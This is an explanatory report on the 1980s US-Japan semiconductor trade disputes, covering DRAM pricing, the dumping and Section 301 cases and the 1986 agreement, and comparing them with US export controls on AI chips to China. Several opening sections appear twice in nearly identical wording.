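# Lessons from the 1980s US-Japan Chip Disputes for AI Chip Controls

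## What were the US-Japan chip disputes, and why compare them with AI chip controls?

The US-Japan chip disputes were a series of trade conflicts over semiconductors between the late 1970s and 1996. Semiconductors, or chips, are pieces of silicon that store data and perform calculations in computers, telephones, cars and other products. American chip makers accused Japanese companies of selling chips too cheaply abroad and of shutting foreign chips out of Japan. In 1986 the two governments signed an agreement to end both practices. In 1987 President Ronald Reagan put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese imports because his administration judged that Japan had broken the agreement.

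AI chip controls are US rules, in force since October 2022, that require licences to export advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China and some other countries. AI chips are processors built for the large amount of calculation needed to train and run AI models. The government justifies the controls on national security grounds. Some people also defend them as a way to make AI development safer, an argument that depends on the controls staying in place and continuing to work. The 1980s dispute is the best-documented earlier case of the US government making policy specifically for the chip industry, with a record that runs from the first lobbying to expiry.

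### The memory chip and its price

Most of the 1980s dispute concerned DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the standard memory chip in computers. One company's DRAM works as well as another's, so buyers choose largely on price. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996), an economist's history of the dispute, reports that DRAMs made up only 7 percent of the US chip market in 1985 but 70 percent of Japanese chip makers' sales to the United States. Between 1978 and 1986, the American share of the world DRAM market fell from 70 to 20 percent, while Japan's rose from under 30 to 75 percent.

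DRAM prices swing sharply because companies spend heavily on research and a factory up front, while each extra chip costs very little in materials and labour. Suppose materials and labour cost 50 cents a chip, and the company must charge $3 to cover research and the factory as well. If demand weakens and the price drops to $2, the company loses money overall, but each chip sold still brings in $1.50 towards bills it has to pay anyway, so it would lose more by stopping production. Other makers are in the same position, so output stays high and the price keeps falling. Makers also get better at producing a chip as they make more of it, which gives them another reason not to cut back in a slump.

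Short product generations give chipmakers little time to earn back development costs. DRAMs that held about 4,000 bits of data (the "4K" chip) appeared in 1973, followed by 16K in 1976, 64K in 1979 and 256K in 1982. Once a new generation costs no more per bit than the old one, sales of the old one can disappear within months, so a slump at the wrong moment can ruin a company. Irwin (1996) recounts in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* that in 1985 American shipments of small computers fell 8 percent after a fivefold rise in three years, and the market for memory chips shrank by 60 percent. A similar slump had occurred in 1974–75, before Japanese competition mattered.

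Chip makers differ in whether they want high or low chip prices. A merchant producer, such as Intel or Micron, makes chips to sell to others, so it benefits from high prices. A captive producer, such as IBM in the 1980s, makes chips mainly for its own products. IBM was then the world's largest chip producer, but it could not make all the chips it needed and bought many from others, so it wanted low prices. Texas Instruments and Motorola sold most of their chips and used some themselves. Micron's sales in 1989 were about 1 percent of IBM's, but Irwin judges the two companies equally pivotal in shaping US policy.

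## What were the US-Japan chip disputes, and why compare them with AI chip controls?

The US-Japan chip disputes were trade conflicts over semiconductors, or chips, between the late 1970s and 1996. Chips are pieces of silicon that store and process data in computers, telephones, cars and other products. American chip makers accused Japanese companies of selling chips too cheaply abroad and shutting foreign chips out of the Japanese market. In 1986 the two governments signed an agreement to end both practices. In 1987 President Ronald Reagan put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese imports because his administration judged that Japan had broken the agreement.

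AI chip controls are US rules, in force since October 2022, that require licences to export advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China and some other countries. AI chips are processors built for the large amount of calculation needed to train and run AI models. The government justifies the controls on national security grounds. Some people also defend them as a way to make AI development safer, an argument that depends on the controls staying in place and continuing to work. The 1980s dispute is an earlier case of the US government making policy around a single chip industry, and it is documented from the first lobbying to the agreement's expiry.

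### The memory chip and its price

The 1980s dispute was mostly about DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the standard memory chip in computers. One company's DRAM works as well as another's, so buyers choose largely on price. DRAMs made up only 7 percent of the US chip market in 1985, according to Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996), an economist's history of the dispute. But they made up 70 percent of Japan's chip exports to the United States. Between 1978 and 1986, the American share of the world DRAM market fell from 70 to 20 percent, while Japan's rose from under 30 to 75 percent.

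DRAM prices swing sharply because makers spend heavily on research and a factory up front, while each extra chip costs very little in materials and labour. Suppose a chip takes 50 cents of materials and labour, and the company must sell it for $3 to recover the research and factory costs as well. If weak demand pushes the price down to $2, the company loses money overall, but each sale still brings in $1.50 towards costs it has to pay anyway, so stopping production would lose more. Every other maker is in the same position, so output stays high and the price keeps falling. Makers also get better at producing a chip as they make more of it, which gives them another reason not to cut back in a slump.

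Short product generations make the memory chip business riskier. The 4K DRAM, which held about 4,000 bits of data, appeared in 1973, followed by the 16K in 1976, the 64K in 1979 and the 256K in 1982. Once a new generation costs no more per bit than the old one, sales of the old one can disappear within months, before its maker has recovered the development costs. Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, recounts that in 1985 American shipments of small computers fell 8 percent after a fivefold rise in three years, and the market for memory chips shrank by 60 percent. The industry had also slumped in 1974–75, before Japanese competition mattered.

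Some chip makers want high chip prices and others want low ones. A merchant producer, such as Intel or Micron, makes chips to sell to others and wants high prices. A captive producer, such as IBM in the 1980s, makes chips mainly for its own products. IBM was the world's largest chip producer, but it wanted low prices because it could not make all the chips it needed and bought many from others. Irwin judges that Micron and IBM mattered equally in shaping US policy, although Micron's 1989 sales were about 1 percent of IBM's.

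### Agencies and laws

Five companies that made chips to sell to other firms founded the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chip makers' lobby, in 1977. The SIA brought its complaints to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, an abbreviation also used for its head), which negotiates trade agreements, and to the Commerce Department, which polices unfairly priced imports. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) negotiated the 1986 agreement and had to carry it out.

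Dumping means selling abroad below the home price, or below a calculated cost of production. Under the American procedure, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Remedies* (2024), the Commerce Department determines whether foreign companies are dumping and by how much, and the International Trade Commission decides whether the imports have injured an American industry. If both answers are yes, the government adds a duty that closes the price gap. The cost test fits DRAMs badly. The company in the example above, selling chips for $2 when their full cost is $3, would legally be dumping while doing what any DRAM maker does in a slump. American producers called such pricing predatory. Irwin argues that weak demand and full factories are enough to explain it, though he adds that Japanese companies, many of them backed by a large bank, could bear the losses for longer.

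Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, any interested party may petition the US Trade Representative (USTR) to investigate a foreign government practice that burdens US commerce, and USTR may also open a case itself. It can then impose tariffs or negotiate an agreement, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) explains. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) used this law to complain about access to Japan's market.

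Export controls work in the opposite direction, stopping a country's own companies from selling certain goods abroad without permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the US controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Exporters apply to BIS for a licence, and their chances depend largely on the review policy for that kind of good. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS starts from the position that it will refuse the application, while under "case-by-case review" it weighs each application on its merits.

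### Two timelines

Irwin's chronology of the Japanese dispute runs from 1977 to 1992. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported how the agreement ended.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1977 | Merchant producers found the SIA |
| 1981–82 | Japanese companies come to dominate DRAMs during a slump; the SIA first asks Washington for help |
| June 1985 | The SIA files a Section 301 petition; Micron files a dumping complaint |
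| December 1985 | The Commerce Department opens its own dumping case on newer DRAMs |
| 31 July 1986 | Reagan announces an agreement with Japan |
| 2 September 1986 | The two governments sign it |
| 27 March 1987 | Reagan announces the retaliatory tariffs |
| 1988 | A panel under the world trade rules of the time finds part of the agreement in breach; DRAM prices soar |
| 1989 | US computer makers found the Computer Systems Policy Project (CSPP) to oppose parts of the agreement |
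| 1991 | The two governments revise the agreement |
| Late 1992 | The foreign share of Japan's chip market passes 20 percent |
| 31 July 1996 | The agreement expires |
| 2 August 1996 | The two governments announce a successor without a market-share target |

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) tabulates the AI chip controls up to September 2025. Law firms' client alerts cover later developments, including Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), Pillsbury's alert on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia and AMD are the two American designers whose chips come up repeatedly in the rules.

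| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS issues the first AI chip controls |
| October 2023 | BIS extends them to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the limits |
| December 2024 | BIS adds advanced memory and more chipmaking tools |
| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme |
| April 2025 | The government restricts Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China |
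| 13 May 2025 | BIS says it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | BIS approves H20 sales to China, with 15 percent of the proceeds going to the government |
| 8 December 2025 | President Trump announces H200 sales to China for a 25 percent fee |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and its equivalents from presumption of denial to case-by-case review |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms that the controls cover Chinese-owned companies abroad |
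| 19 November 2026 | A new rule restricts remote use of AI chips by Chinese companies and formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

### Why people compare the two

Reason's *The First Semiconductor Trade War*, a magazine article on the 1987 tariffs, opens with a president announcing measures to defend American chip makers against an Asian competitor, and only then identifies him as Reagan. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Looking back 20 years to learn lessons from the U.S.-Japan chip war*, an essay by Paul Nadeau, opens with his trip to a library for Chris Miller's 2022 book *Chip War*, where he found a 1989 book of the same name about Japan. He sees real overlap between the two periods. In both, Americans believed that a foreign challenger was eroding their lead by partly unfair means, and worried that their defence would come to depend on foreign technology.

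The two cases are also politically similar. In both, Washington used its hold over part of the chip trade as leverage against an Asian rival, and a small number of companies were at the centre. In the 1980s a handful of merchant producers drove the lobbying through an association that still employed only 13 people in 1992. Today the controls and Nvidia's products have changed in response to each other. When BIS restricted the A100 and H100 in 2022, Nvidia brought out the A800 and H800 for China, and when BIS restricted those, Nvidia brought out the H20. With so much at stake, these few companies have strong reason to watch each revision closely and lobby over it.

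The obvious difference is that the 1980s policy restrained imports, while today's restrains exports. The 1986 agreement put a floor under Japanese prices and pressed Japan to buy more foreign chips, and both measures promised American producers more revenue. Export controls take customers away from those producers, so companies that would once have lobbied to keep a chip policy now have a motive to lobby against it. *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (Bown 2020) had already described a reluctant industry in the tariff conflict with China. There are other differences too, including that Japan was an American ally and China is not.

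### Durable, captured, traded away

Law firms that track the controls describe their course differently. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend since 2022 of BIS expanding them, "albeit in fits and starts". Miller & Chevalier stresses that the government has increasingly used export controls as a tool of foreign policy, and less as a national security measure. Both can be right, because the government can expand the controls while bargaining with parts of them. We can assess such judgements separately by looking at three outcomes, each with its own evidence.

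| Outcome | Meaning | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable | The control still restricts its original targets after changes of government, market and diplomacy | A new administration keeps or tightens it, and the targets still struggle to get the chips | BIS licenses what it used to refuse, or the targets get the chips anyway |
| Captured | The companies that a policy affects set its terms, for their own benefit and against its stated purpose | The terms follow the companies' requests and the stated purpose suffers | The government imposes costly terms over the companies' objections |
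| Traded away | The government loosens a control in exchange for something unrelated to its purpose, such as money, minerals or diplomatic calm | The loosening comes with a payment or a foreign concession, and officials link the two | The government has a security reason that would hold without the deal, or keeps the control out of trade talks |

A test of whether chip controls last has to consider more than the text of the rules. A control can remain in force but become ineffective through diversion, the movement of controlled chips to buyers or countries that are not allowed to have them. Renting can have the same effect, because a Chinese company may use chips in a foreign data centre without importing them. The November 2026 rule addresses this gap. Relaxing a control does not always mean it has collapsed, since chips improve quickly and permission to sell an older one may leave the best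 ones out of reach. The test should therefore consider how far the permitted chip lags behind the best. The H200 was Nvidia's second-best AI chip when Trump announced the sales, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

Capture is the hardest of the three to establish. A company that lobbies for a change and gets it may have persuaded officials on the merits. Helping chip makers was a stated aim of the 1986 agreement, so their gains from it are weak evidence of capture unless someone shows that officials sacrificed another aim. The purpose of today's controls is also open to argument, because the mission statement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) includes "economic objectives" as well as national security.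 An official who loosens a rule to help Nvidia sell abroad could claim to be serving the agency's mission. The strongest evidence of capture would be a term that the companies wanted and the government's own security officials opposed.

Bargaining alone does not count as trading a control away. When Reagan announced the 1986 agreement, the United States suspended its Section 301 case and a pending dumping case (Reagan Library, 1986). In return, Japan made promises about dumping and market access, which were the subjects of those cases. The US government's 15 percent share of H20 proceeds is different, because the payment does not change what the chip can do in China. According to the Congressional Research Service, some former officials objected that Washington had previously refused to negotiate security decisions on such terms. Their objection is strongest if BIS would have refused the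 licences without the money, which is difficult to know from outside. One decision can also meet two of the definitions at once, since a company may press for a sale while the government takes a fee for allowing it. Telling the two apart then depends on who asked first and what each side got.

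## How did US chip makers get their government to act against Japan?

The push for action in the 1980s came first from US chip makers, who lobbied for years before their government did much. They campaigned in Washington in 1981 and 1982 and got vague promises from Japan. In 1985 they asked for much the same things, and about a year later the US government had pressed Japan into an agreement. By then the chip makers' losses were far larger, and the White House wanted to show Congress that it was tough on Japanese trade barriers. The chip makers had also decided to file formal legal complaints, which officials had to answer by fixed dates.

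### A lobby with two kinds of member

The founders of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) were executives of Intel, AMD, National Semiconductor, Fairchild and Motorola. Their companies competed and sued each other over patents, but they all wanted protection for chip designs, better tax treatment of research and more attention in Washington to Japan. At first they got little. When chip executives warned Robert Strauss, President Carter's trade representative, that the Japanese were coming, he reportedly answered, "So?" In 1979 the International Trade Commission, reporting to a Senate subcommittee, concluded that the American industry could keep its lead.

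In 1982 the SIA admitted captive producers, including IBM, Hewlett-Packard and AT&T, because its few members had too little influence in Washington. The larger companies added influence, but IBM had reason to avoid a trade fight, since it wanted cheap chips and had large investments in Japan. Because the SIA took positions by consensus, IBM could in practice block the ones it disliked most. Many merchant producers had accused Japanese companies of dumping since the late 1970s, yet the SIA never filed a dumping petition. Texas Instruments, a merchant producer, was also cautious, because it made chips in Japan and shipped some of them to the United States.

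Irwin reports that the SIA spent only about $1 million a year on Washington work in the mid-1980s, not counting what member companies spent themselves. It kept its small staff in San Jose, California, and relied on its members' Washington offices and a law firm, Dewey Ballantine. Chief executives did much of the lobbying in person. Robert Noyce of Intel, a co-inventor of the integrated circuit, reportedly spent 20 percent of his time in Washington in the early 1980s, and executives like him could get meetings that an association's staff could not.

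Four merchant producers also gave $354,318 in campaign money through political action committees in 1985–86, 40 percent more than in the previous two years. The money probably mattered less than access to officials. The electrical workers' union gave $1.6 million over the same two years, and it had just lost to the SIA in a dispute over tariffs on imported chips, which the union wanted to keep. The SIA opposed the tariffs because American companies assembled many of their chips in Southeast Asia and paid the tariff when they brought them home. Early in 1985 the US and Japanese governments agreed to remove most of them. Japanese companies and their trade association spent about $1.1 million between 1985 and 1987 fighting the SIA's main petition, so neither side simply outspent the other.

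### Why the 1981–82 campaign failed

The first serious campaign began in the autumn of 1981, during a slump in which Japanese companies took 70 percent of the market for 64K DRAMs. Noyce, Charles Sporck of National Semiconductor and Jerry Sanders of AMD began visiting Washington regularly. Clyde Prestowitz, a Commerce Department official who took their side, recalled that they asked for an end to dumping, an equal chance to sell in Japan and an end to the copying of American designs. Most other officials suspected them of wanting protection from competition.

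The industry's troubles did not look serious enough to overcome that suspicion. Merchant producers' sales fell 7.1 percent in 1981, after growing almost 30 percent in each of the previous three years, and the companies still made a pretax profit in 1982. American companies held about twice Japan's share of the world chip market. The whole economy was in recession, so chip makers were one of many industries seeking help from an administration that had come to office promising free trade.

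The chip makers also gave officials nothing formal to act on. Motorola came close to filing a dumping petition on 64K chips in early 1982. It held back partly because Hitachi was a business partner and partly because IBM, newly admitted to the SIA, strongly opposed a petition. Instead, Motorola asked the Commerce Department to monitor Japanese prices informally. A Commerce official warned MITI that the department might do so, and Japanese companies cut their exports. A few months later, the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into whether Japanese companies were colluding to raise prices in the United States. The investigation came to nothing, but it showed how little officials in Washington agreed on what the problem was.

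The SIA considered a Section 301 petition in 1982 as well, but William Brock, the trade representative, advised against it because the case looked weak. He set up a joint working group with Japan instead. Prestowitz, who co-led the American side, complained that before the talks began, other departments had barred him from asking for a specific market share, collecting price data or hinting at retaliation. The two governments produced general statements in 1982 and 1983, and MITI's negotiator added in a confidential note that the ministry would encourage large Japanese companies to buy more American chips.

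Demand was booming again by mid-1983, and the executives went back to filling orders. According to *Demanding Results* (Kunkel, 2001), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with the American negotiators, the American share of Japan's market rose from around 10 to almost 12 percent in the boom, then fell below 10 percent when demand collapsed. Alan Wolff, the SIA's main lawyer, told Kunkel that the talks had been "a complete waste of time other than as a learning process". The industry had learned to distrust any promise that lacked a numerical target and a threat to enforce it.

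During the boom, Congress made it easier for the SIA to complain about Japan. *Defining Unreasonableness in Section 301 of 1974 Trade Act*, a law journal note, explains that the statute covered foreign practices that were "unjustifiable, unreasonable, or discriminatory", but Congress had never defined "unreasonable". In 1984, with the SIA's encouragement, Congress amended the law so that the word included any practice that denied "fair and equitable market opportunities". The SIA could now complain about low sales in Japan without pointing to quotas or tariffs, which Japan had mostly abolished by then.

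### The slump of 1985

Prices then fell much further than they had in 1981. A 256K DRAM cost about $31 in early 1984 and $3 by the middle of 1985, according to Irwin. *The Origins of the U.S.-Japanese Semiconductor Dispute* (Hart, 1987) puts the fall slightly later, with monthly prices of $4.75 in July 1985 and $2.75 in October. Merchant producers went from a pretax profit of more than 14 percent of sales in 1984 to a loss of almost 10 percent in 1985. They cut about 55,000 jobs, nearly a fifth of their workforce. Intel, AMD, Motorola and National Semiconductor stopped making DRAMs and Mostek went bankrupt, which left Texas Instruments and Micron as the only American companies still making DRAMs for sale.

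The American share of the world DRAM market fell from 70 to 20 percent. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, reported an even steeper fall within the US market, where American merchant producers' share dropped from 100 percent in 1975 to 5 percent in 1986. Those figures exclude the chips that IBM and AT&T continued to make for themselves.

Japanese competition explains only part of the 1985 losses. A US government working group calculated that falling demand caused three-quarters of the drop in American chip companies' revenue, and lost market share caused the rest. Japanese companies were losing money and laying off workers too. But Japan had a large trade surplus with the United States and a growing reputation in Congress for unfairness, so it was easy to blame.

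Conditions in Washington had also changed. The economy was in its third year of growth, so fewer industries were competing for officials' attention. The strong dollar had helped produce a huge trade deficit, and Congress was considering bills that would have forced the president to punish countries with a trade surplus. To head those bills off, the administration decided to push other countries to open their markets, which looked tough and did not require closing the American one. Reagan announced the approach in a September 1985 speech, and the trade representative's office began opening Section 301 cases on its own initiative for the first time.

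The SIA's complaint about access to Japan's market suited this policy well. Kunkel reports that the SIA's lawyers sounded out officials in February 1985 and that Brock, who had turned them away in 1982, now encouraged them to file.

### The Section 301 petition

The SIA filed its petition on 14 June 1985, after charging its members a special levy to cover the estimated $900,000 cost. An earlier draft, which Intel and AMD supported, called for restraints on imports of Japanese chips if talks on market access failed. IBM and other big buyers objected, and the SIA removed the demand so that they would not oppose the whole petition. The final version still recommended sanctions if Japan refused to settle, but only sanctions that left American chip users with adequate supplies.

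The SIA's main evidence was a comparison of market shares. In 1984 American companies made 83 percent of chip sales in the United States, 55 percent in Europe and 47 percent in the rest of Asia, but only 11 percent in Japan. Their share in Japan had stayed around 10 percent for a decade, even though Japan had lifted its formal restrictions in 1975. The SIA blamed "buy Japan" attitudes, which it said the Japanese government condoned, and the big electronics companies' practice of buying chips from each other.

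Economists at the Office of Management and Budget, the Council of Economic Advisers and the Justice Department were unconvinced. Irwin, who worked on the council's staff in 1986–87, sets out their case and clearly sympathizes with it. Section 301 was a remedy against government practices, and the SIA could name past practices but no current ones. Companies that make their own chips or stick to suppliers they know break no trade rule, and IBM and AT&T also made their own chips.

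The economists could also explain the market shares without assuming a barrier in Japan. Each country's companies led in their home market, and American companies did well in Europe because they had long had factories there, while a tariff kept Japanese chips out. By the SIA's own numbers, foreign companies already had nearly 20 percent of Japan's market, excluding chips that Japanese companies made for their own use. The American market was not fully open either. Electronics distributors reportedly avoided Japanese chips for fear of losing their American suppliers, and Japanese chip makers had only one distributor that covered the whole United States.

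The Semiconductor Industry Association had told Congress and the public for years that subsidies gave Japanese chip makers an unfair advantage, and it estimated the aid at between $507 million and $2 billion for 1976–82. The economists replied that the US government spent ten times as much as Japan's on chip research in 1986, though mostly for defence. They objected most to the remedy, saying that requiring Japan's government to raise its companies' prices and arrange their purchases would create a worldwide cartel run by governments.

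On evidence, the SIA argued that nobody should expect direct proof. Its 1983 report on Japanese policy had argued that years of protection had shaped Japanese buying habits, and that Japan owed foreign companies an "affirmative action program" to undo the damage. The report described American products that sold well in Japan until a Japanese company brought out something similar. By Wolff's account, Brock compared Japan to a southern university in the 1950s with no minority students, which he said plainly had a problem of access whether or not anyone could name an applicant it had turned down.

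The analogy is weaker than it sounds, since a Japanese buyer could have ordinary commercial reasons to prefer a Japanese supplier. In 1981 the American company Hewlett-Packard reported far fewer defects in Japanese 16K chips than in American ones. But American officials had private reports that sales representatives of Japanese companies met regularly to fix prices and divide up customers. Kunkel takes this from the economist Kenneth Flamm, who was allowed to read confidential papers. The reports concerned simpler single-function chips rather than DRAMs, and nobody openly investigated them, but they may still have hardened officials' attitudes toward Japan.

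The law left the decision to the trade representative, who could ignore other agencies' advice, so the SIA did not have to persuade the economists. By then Clayton Yeutter held the post. In the mid-1970s Wolff had been general counsel at the trade representative's office, where Yeutter was a deputy and Michael Smith, now Yeutter's deputy, was chief textile negotiator. Irwin thinks these contacts helped the petition get a sympathetic hearing. But Wolff told Kunkel that Yeutter's first reaction was to compare the chip makers to the textile industry and accuse them of "carving up markets".

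The industry also pressed the administration through Congress. The SIA organised a support group of 20 members from both parties, and 180 members of Congress sent the administration letters that the SIA's lawyers had drafted. Senator Alan Cranston of California arranged for the industry to meet George Shultz, the Secretary of State, whose department usually defended Japan. The charts of market shares apparently impressed Shultz, and the State Department objected less afterwards. On 11 July, less than a month after the filing, Yeutter opened the case.

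### The dumping cases

The SIA needed consensus to act, but individual companies could file complaints on their own. On 24 June 1985, ten days after the petition, Micron filed a dumping complaint about 64K DRAMs. Micron, based in Boise, Idaho, made only memory chips and was not then an SIA member, so IBM could not stop it from filing. The SIA stayed neutral. Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments sent representatives to testify in support, while IBM and AT&T took no position, which officials generally read as consent.

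On 30 September, Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor broke with other American chip makers and filed a complaint about EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data without power and can be erased and reprogrammed. Their evidence included a memo that a Commerce Department official had publicised in June. In it, Hitachi's American arm urged its distributors to keep undercutting rivals' EPROM prices by 10 percent and guaranteed them a 25 percent profit for doing so. Hitachi blamed an overzealous employee. Texas Instruments, the largest American maker of EPROMs, again was not among the complainants.

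The Commerce Department then went further than any company had. Prestowitz proposed that the government start its own dumping case on 256K DRAMs and every later generation, including chips not yet on sale. The government had previously used this power only in connection with steel. J. Michael Farren, another Commerce official, told Kunkel that private complaints always arrived about a year too late because chip generations changed so fast. Prestowitz wrote in his memoir that a second motive was to gain bargaining leverage over Japan.

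Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige took the proposal to a cabinet-level group on unfair trade that Reagan had just put him in charge of. He asked whether any agency opposed enforcing the dumping laws. Officials from five agencies had concerns, but it was awkward to oppose enforcing the law, and none formally blocked him. Reagan signed the order in December 1985. Summing up the whole episode, Irwin credited the agreement to organised producers and "compliant government agencies", meaning the Commerce Department and the trade representative's office. "Compliant" seems too weak here, because Commerce was leading.

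In these cases, the Commerce Department announced preliminary dumping margins in March 1986, which were the gaps between the prices charged and the prices it considered fair. They ranged from about 20 to 109 percent on 256K and larger DRAMs and from about 22 to 188 percent on EPROMs. Importers immediately had to post bonds for those amounts.

These figures compared prices with the department's own estimate of full cost plus profit, so a high margin did not prove that a company was selling at a loss. Only one Japanese company had supplied profit data on 64K chips that the department could verify. That company had earned more than the 8 percent minimum profit the law required the department to assume. The department assumed that the other companies had been as profitable, which raised the prices it considered fair for them too.

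In May 1986 the International Trade Commission voted four to two that Japanese 64K chips had injured the American industry. The majority relied on the producers' poor finances and the collapse in prices. Anne Brunsdale, one of the two dissenters, thought the industry was going through an ordinary slump. She pointed out that Japan's share of American purchases of these chips had fallen from 29.3 percent in 1983 to 13.5 percent in 1985. Over those three years American and Japanese makers together had earned a gross margin of almost 18 percent on the chips.

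### The national security argument

Because chips went into weapons as well as computers, US chip makers could have argued that Japanese imports threatened national security. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows the president to restrict imports on those grounds. The industry never seriously tried this route. The likely remedy was a tariff or quota on chips, which IBM would have fought, and better access to Japan's market was hard to present as a defence matter.

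US chip makers could not have counted on much help from the security agencies. The Pentagon stayed neutral because one faction worried about depending on foreign chips while another wanted cheap Japanese components and good relations with an important ally. The National Security Council opposed any trade action against Japan. The Central Intelligence Agency was concerned about dependence on foreign chips, and a Pentagon advisory board shared that concern in a 1987 report, but by then the US-Japan chip agreement was in force.

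The security argument worked better on trade officials. Smith told Kunkel that briefings from the CIA and the Defense Department had convinced him and Yeutter that the country must not lose its chip industry. Yeutter said that the security issues "overwhelmed the economics of the situation" and that he could not say so publicly because much of the evidence was secret. Both men were defending a controversial deal ten years later, so some of this may be hindsight. But Irwin reports that Yeutter argued the security case in cabinet-level meetings, against the president's National Security Advisor.

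The episode is stronger evidence that security agencies had little influence once trade officials and Congress had made up their minds than that chip makers had captured US policy. The companies wanted the policy and the National Security Council opposed it, but the council's concern was keeping Japan friendly as an ally, and trade officials openly wanted to save the chip makers.

### Why chip buyers did not object

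Computer makers had the most to lose from higher chip prices. Semiconductors made up 6.4 percent of the value of the computer industry's output in 1982 and 15 percent in 1986. Many of these companies belonged to the American Electronics Association (AEA), a large and varied group that also included SIA members. The SIA consulted the AEA before and after filing its petition, and the AEA wrote to the trade representative in support.

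The final petition gave buyers little to fear. It no longer included a demand for restraints on chip imports, and it was mainly about selling more in Japan, which many AEA members wanted for their own products. The dumping cases were a more obvious danger, but Irwin reports that buyers saw the high margins as a bargaining tool and did not believe anyone would apply them. They changed their minds after the agreement, when prices rose and computer makers formed their own lobby.

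Companies that made chipmaking equipment publicly objected to action against Japan, since Japanese factories were keeping many of them in business. But they do not seem to have lobbied. Chip workers mostly stayed out of the dispute, perhaps because many could move to other high-technology companies without losing pay.

### The deadline

The petitions gave the campaign a timetable, which it had lacked in 1982. A dumping case had to end within about 280 days, and the Commerce Department nearly always found dumping, so Japanese companies could expect heavy duties unless their government settled. Section 301 also set a deadline. Once the trade representative had accepted the petition, the administration's credibility depended on getting a result, so even agencies that disliked the case had reason to want a deal.

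Congress raised the pressure again in May 1986, when the House of Representatives voted 408 to 5 to recommend retaliation if Japan did not agree to open its market. In late June Smith told the Japanese negotiators, apparently as a bluff, that the cabinet was ready to retaliate. The final rulings on EPROMs and 256K chips were due on 30 July and 1 August. Shortly before midnight on 30 July, Japan accepted most of what the SIA had asked for.

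## What did the 1986 agreement require, and how was it enforced?

The agreement made Japan's government responsible for the prices that private Japanese companies charged for chips in the United States and, less clearly, everywhere else. Its trade ministry, MITI, had no legal power to set those prices. It tried to raise them by getting companies to make and export fewer chips, and when the US government judged the results inadequate, Reagan imposed tariffs. By November 1987 he was satisfied about dumping but not about American chip sales in Japan, so he lifted only some of the tariffs.

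### The talks and the dumping findings

Talks began in earnest early in 1986. MITI worked with the Electronic Industries Association of Japan (EIAJ), the Japanese companies' trade body, and USTR worked with the SIA. Only officials could attend the formal sessions at USTR's offices in Washington, but Irwin reports that SIA representatives were often in the next room, ready to tell the negotiators what they would accept. In September, Yeutter told an SIA dinner that his office had joked about the chip executives becoming "permanent fixtures" there. Irwin concludes that USTR wanted any agreement that satisfied the SIA.

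MITI first tried to settle in January 1986 by offering American chip makers a floor price on Japanese exports to the US market. The chip makers refused, Hart recounts, because Japanese companies could still have sold cheaply everywhere else. American electronics companies would then have had good reason to move their factories abroad. MITI also approached individual SIA members, possibly to divide them, and reportedly offered American suppliers a fifth of the purchases of Japan's five largest chip users by 1990. The SIA turned this down because it would have raised the American share of the whole Japanese market by only about four percentage points, to 13 percent.

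The dumping cases weakened MITI's position. In March 1986 the Commerce Department calculated a preliminary weighted average dumping margin of 39.68 percent on 256K and 1M DRAMs. Importers were posting bonds at these rates, so the duties were effectively already in place. In late April the department calculated a final average margin of 20.75 percent on the older 64K chip. In May the International Trade Commission found that the 64K imports had injured American producers, so Japanese companies could expect the same finding on the newer chips.

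Almost everyone except Micron wanted to avoid final duties, which would have raised chip costs for American computer makers but not for their foreign competitors, and would have done nothing for American chip makers' sales in Europe and Asia. Japanese companies also preferred to settle because they would keep the extra money if they raised prices themselves, while duties would go to the US Treasury.

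### What the two governments signed

Yeutter and Japan's ambassador exchanged notes on 2 September 1986, and the agreement was to run until 31 July 1991. Washington sent a copy to the members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), then the world trade treaty. *Arrangement Concerning Trade in Semiconductor Products* (GATT, 1986) reproduces the text. On market access, Japan's government promised to "impress upon" its companies the need to take up opportunities with foreign suppliers, and to set up an organisation to help foreign companies sell in Japan. The 20 percent target was in a secret letter, so the public text contained no figure.

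To prevent dumping in the United States, the governments set up two systems. For EPROMs and DRAMs of 256K and above, the Commerce Department suspended its dumping cases and made an agreement with the Japanese companies. Each company reported its American sales and its actual and expected costs. Every quarter, the department gave each company a foreign market value (FMV) for each chip, the lowest price at which the company could sell it in the United States. For a list of other chips, including microprocessors and static memories, companies reported their costs and prices to MITI. If the US government believed a company was selling one of these chips below fair value, the governments would consult for up to 14 days. Japan would take "appropriate actions" under its own laws to stop such sales. The United States kept the right to open new dumping cases.

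The wording was much weaker on sales to third countries, meaning everywhere outside Japan and the United States. Japan would "monitor, as appropriate, costs and export prices" in order to prevent dumping. It did not promise to act on what it found, and the section had no timetable for consultations. MITI later denied that it was responsible for stopping dumping in these markets. Irwin thinks the phrase "in order to prevent dumping" implies some responsibility. The contrast with the firmer wording on the US market favours MITI's reading. But the chip makers had rejected MITI's January offer because it left out third countries, so MITI almost certainly knew what the Americans wanted.

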